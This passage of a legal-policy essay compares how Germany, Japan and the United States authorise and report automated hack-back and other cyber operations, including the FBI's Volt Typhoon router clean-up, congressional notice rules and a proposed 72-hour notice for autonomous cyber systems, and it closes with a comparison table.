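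Germany is also reforming the law on its intelligence services, and Simone Ruf criticised the reform in *Just Security* in November 2026. According to interface, a think tank, the reform would give the foreign intelligence service, the BND, similar powers to the two police forces. The police rules on court orders and notice would not automatically apply to the BND, which may be the service most likely to operate against a foreign State.

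### Private companies acting for the United States

American companies may not hack back on their own authority, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access someone else's computer without permission. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on 12 August, creates a programme in which vetted companies can spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups for the government.

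The programme has two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. They must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure people, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The memorandum gave them 60 days, until 11 October, to agree detailed procedures, which must include coordination with the State Department, the military and the intelligence agencies.

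The memorandum makes no exception for urgent cases. A company that discovers an imminent attack on critical infrastructure must immediately notify the centre that runs the programme, which tells the Justice Department, but giving notice does not entitle the company to strike. If an approved operation goes beyond its limits, the company has to stop, reduce the harm and notify the centre. The examples of such errors all concern American people or systems. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell a foreign government that a company has disabled the wrong server in that government's territory.

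The memorandum encourages the centre to use automation to streamline the programme, so software could presumably find targets and draft the paperwork. A system that launched an operation before the directors approved it would break the rules, even if the operation was justified. The directors might be able to approve a package that covers repeated action against one group's servers and lets software decide when to act. But the package would have to describe the operation in enough detail for them to review it, which would be impossible for a hack-back against an unknown attacker.

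The programme covers only groups that do not belong to a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction. Officials assume a group meets this condition unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, which makes approval easier but causes a problem under international law. If the criminals have no link to State B, B may have done nothing that would justify a countermeasure. If they work for B, B may not have been called on to stop. In either case, B can hold the United States responsible because the companies act under the government's control.

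The law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) points out that US approval gives a company no immunity under another country's law. Prosecutors there could charge the company's employees with hacking even if it had met every US requirement. Cooley also thinks it is uncertain whether the US exemption for law enforcement would protect a company against a civil claim in the United States.

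An earlier bill, which Congress never passed, would have left more of the decision to companies. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let victims of hacking enter an attacker's computer for limited purposes without facing criminal charges. A company would first have had to send the FBI a notice identifying the target and explaining how it would avoid damaging other people's machines, then wait for the FBI to acknowledge it. Software could have sent such a notice and waited for the reply.

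### Telling the owners of hacked routers

The Japanese and German laws both provide for notifying a machine's owner. An American operation against Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States attributes to the Chinese government, shows how such notice works in practice. Jxck describes the operation as one of the cases that persuaded people in Japan that their country needed similar powers.

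The hackers had taken over hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices, mostly old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. They sent their traffic through these routers to hide the origin of their intrusions into critical infrastructure. The owners had done nothing wrong and generally did not know their equipment was involved.

The FBI first tested its commands on the same router models to make sure they would not break anything. It then obtained authority from a federal court in Texas. Under a 2016 change to the federal rules, one judge can approve remote searches of hacked computers in many districts at once, so the FBI did not need a separate warrant for each district with a router.

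In December 2023 the FBI sent the commands, which deleted the malware and blocked the routers from contacting the machines that controlled them. The Justice Department announced the operation on 31 January 2024 and said the commands did not affect the routers' normal functions or collect the content of anyone's communications. Restarting a router removed the block and left the router open to infection again.

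Federal rules require officers to make reasonable efforts to notify the person whose computer they searched, though a court can let them delay. After the operation, the FBI contacted the router owners it could find and asked internet providers to notify the rest. The late notice was still useful because an owner who knew about the infection could replace the router.

The court approved a set of commands for a described group of machines without considering each router separately, and software could carry out those commands on hundreds of devices. An automatic response could partly follow this pattern. But investigators had already studied this malware and knew what they would delete, and an American search warrant normally has to be carried out within fourteen days. Such a warrant could not authorise a system to wait for months and then attack whatever server seemed responsible.

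The operation also took place in the United States, so the U.S. government did not have to make a demand of any other country before cleaning the routers. If the routers had been in another country, a Texas judge's approval would not have resolved a complaint that the operation violated that country's sovereignty.

### Reports to Congress

American military and intelligence operations follow separate rules. For covert action, which the government does not intend to acknowledge, the President must decide that the action is necessary and record that decision in a written finding. If there is no time to write one, officials must record the decision immediately and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve an action that has already happened.

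The US President should normally inform the intelligence committees of Congress before a covert action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the President can limit this notice to eight senior members of Congress. If the President gives no prior notice, he or she must inform the committees in a timely fashion and explain why. A finding, which is the President's written approval of a covert action, can cover a continuing programme, so it could perhaps authorise a system to respond automatically to a named adversary. The President would still have to approve the system before its first strike.

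Military cyber operations usually fall outside these rules. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), Congress must be told about certain raids against named individuals within 48 hours, but the Defense Department briefs the defence committees on its offensive and significant defensive cyber operations only once a quarter.

Section 395 of Title 10 of the US Code requires the Defense Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. It covers offensive and defensive operations against a foreign country outside acknowledged hostilities when, for example, there is a medium or high risk of collateral effects or political retaliation. An automatic strike on a server in a foreign country could easily qualify. Because notice is due after the operation, there would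 be ample time to give it even if the strike took twenty seconds.

The public rules on reporting do not require a person to approve each military operation, though operational orders may well do so. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it excludes cyber capabilities.

### A proposed notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that a government should notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber system for use. The rule would apply to systems that can start an offensive operation that might affect civilian infrastructure without human approval at the time. In the notice, the government would confirm that officials had established who was responsible for the deployment and had assessed whether it was proportionate. It would also identify the intended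 targets and foreseeable side effects, without handing over the classified evidence.

The period for notifying legislators starts when officials authorise the system, which suits an automatic response better than a duty triggered by each strike. If A switched its system on in January and the system disabled B's server in March, the legislators would have known about the system for weeks, but if it struck an hour after A switched it on, they might hear about the strike before they were told about the system.

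A written notice can be an empty formality, so the proposal would let legislators hold a closed session to question the officials who carried out the review. Officials can more easily write that a review took place than answer detailed questions about one that did not. Malik and colleagues admit that they know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight, and that legislators often avoid such laborious checks.

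They then examined whether six oversight bodies could lawfully receive the notice, and found that at most one could, the intelligence committees of the US Congress. Even these qualify only for covert action, not for military operations. The other bodies fail for different reasons:

- **Australia:** the law excludes particular operations from the committee's work, whether past, current or proposed.
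- **United Kingdom:** the committee can consider a particular operation only if it and the Prime Minister agree that the operation is no longer under way.
- **France:** the law withholds current operations and the government's instructions about them.
- **Germany:** the oversight panel covers the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units, and the government can refuse some information.
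- **India:** the defence committee has no legal right to classified briefings on operations.

The British and Australian results are surprising because those committees have strong rights to see secret material. Malik and colleagues explain that governments accepted this access partly because the committees would stay out of current operations. They did the scoring themselves, but they based it on the wording of the statutes, which anyone can check. The finding covers only these six bodies, which do not include the US defence committees covered by section 395.

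One reform proposal uses Canada as a model. A Canadian minister can block the review of a current operation but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. The proposal would also require the government to give legislators the notice when the operation starts, so the minister could postpone only the review. This is a reasonable compromise, since legislators would hold a record that the government could not quietly rewrite after a mistake.

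The proposal's exemption for purely defensive tools could be a serious loophole. State A would probably describe its system as defensive because it acts only in response to an attack. The proposal would work better if the duty applied to any system that can disable equipment outside its operator's network.

### Why approval at home does not satisfy State B

Even if A's police, ministers and legislators followed every domestic rule before A disabled the server, B could still object that A had not called on it to stop. Under Article 3 of the Articles on State Responsibility, international law decides whether an act is wrongful, even if the acting State's own law permits it, so a State cannot cancel its obligations to others by passing a statute. Under Article 32, a responsible State also cannot use its own law to avoid its duties to stop the wrongful act and repair the damage.

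The two kinds of notice also provide different information. A commission in A can check whether the police had good evidence and stayed within their powers, but it does not hear B's side.

The emergency exceptions also differ. A Japanese officer who may skip the commission's approval does not necessarily meet the test for an urgent countermeasure, and neither exception removes the need for a prior demand. Likewise, a demand to B that meets every requirement would not protect a Japanese officer who had failed to consult the Foreign Minister.

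A can still use its domestic procedure to help meet the international notice requirement. It could require whoever approves an operation, or the activation of an automatic system, to confirm in writing that A has called on the responsible State to stop, and when it did so. Japan's consultation is a good place for this check because the ministry that reviews the operation would also send the demand.

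The table compares the domestic rules. The German row follows the June bill.

| Rule | Before the operation | After the operation | Urgent exception | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, servers abroad | Police or military consult the Foreign Minister; commission approves | Officers tell the server's administrator | Commission hears afterwards; Foreign Minister still comes first | Probably yes, a designated officer or service member |
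| Germany, Federal Police | Court approves data-collecting intrusions into private systems | Police notify the machine's owner | Senior officials can order; court must confirm within three days | Yes where a court order is needed; otherwise unclear |
| US programme for private companies | Two directors approve each operation in writing | Company reports errors to the centre | None | Yes |
| US court-approved malware removal | Judge approves the commands and the group of machines | FBI makes reasonable efforts to tell owners | None used in the router case | Yes, but not for each machine |
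| Lapsed US bill on hack-back | Company notifies the FBI and waits for acknowledgement | No general duty to tell the machine's owner | None | Not expressly |
| US covert action | President approves; intelligence committees normally hear | Committees hear in a timely fashion if they had no prior notice | Written finding can follow within 48 hours; notice can be limited or late | Yes, the President, though possibly for a whole programme |
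| US military cyber operations | Reporting statutes require no notice to Congress | Defence committees hear within 48 hours of sensitive operations, and quarterly | None needed, because notice comes afterwards | Reporting statutes do not say |
| Malik and colleagues' proposal | Oversight body hears within 72 hours of the system's authorisation, possibly before any strike | Oversight body publishes a redacted finding | Minister can postpone the review, but not the notice | Yes for the deployment, no for each strike |
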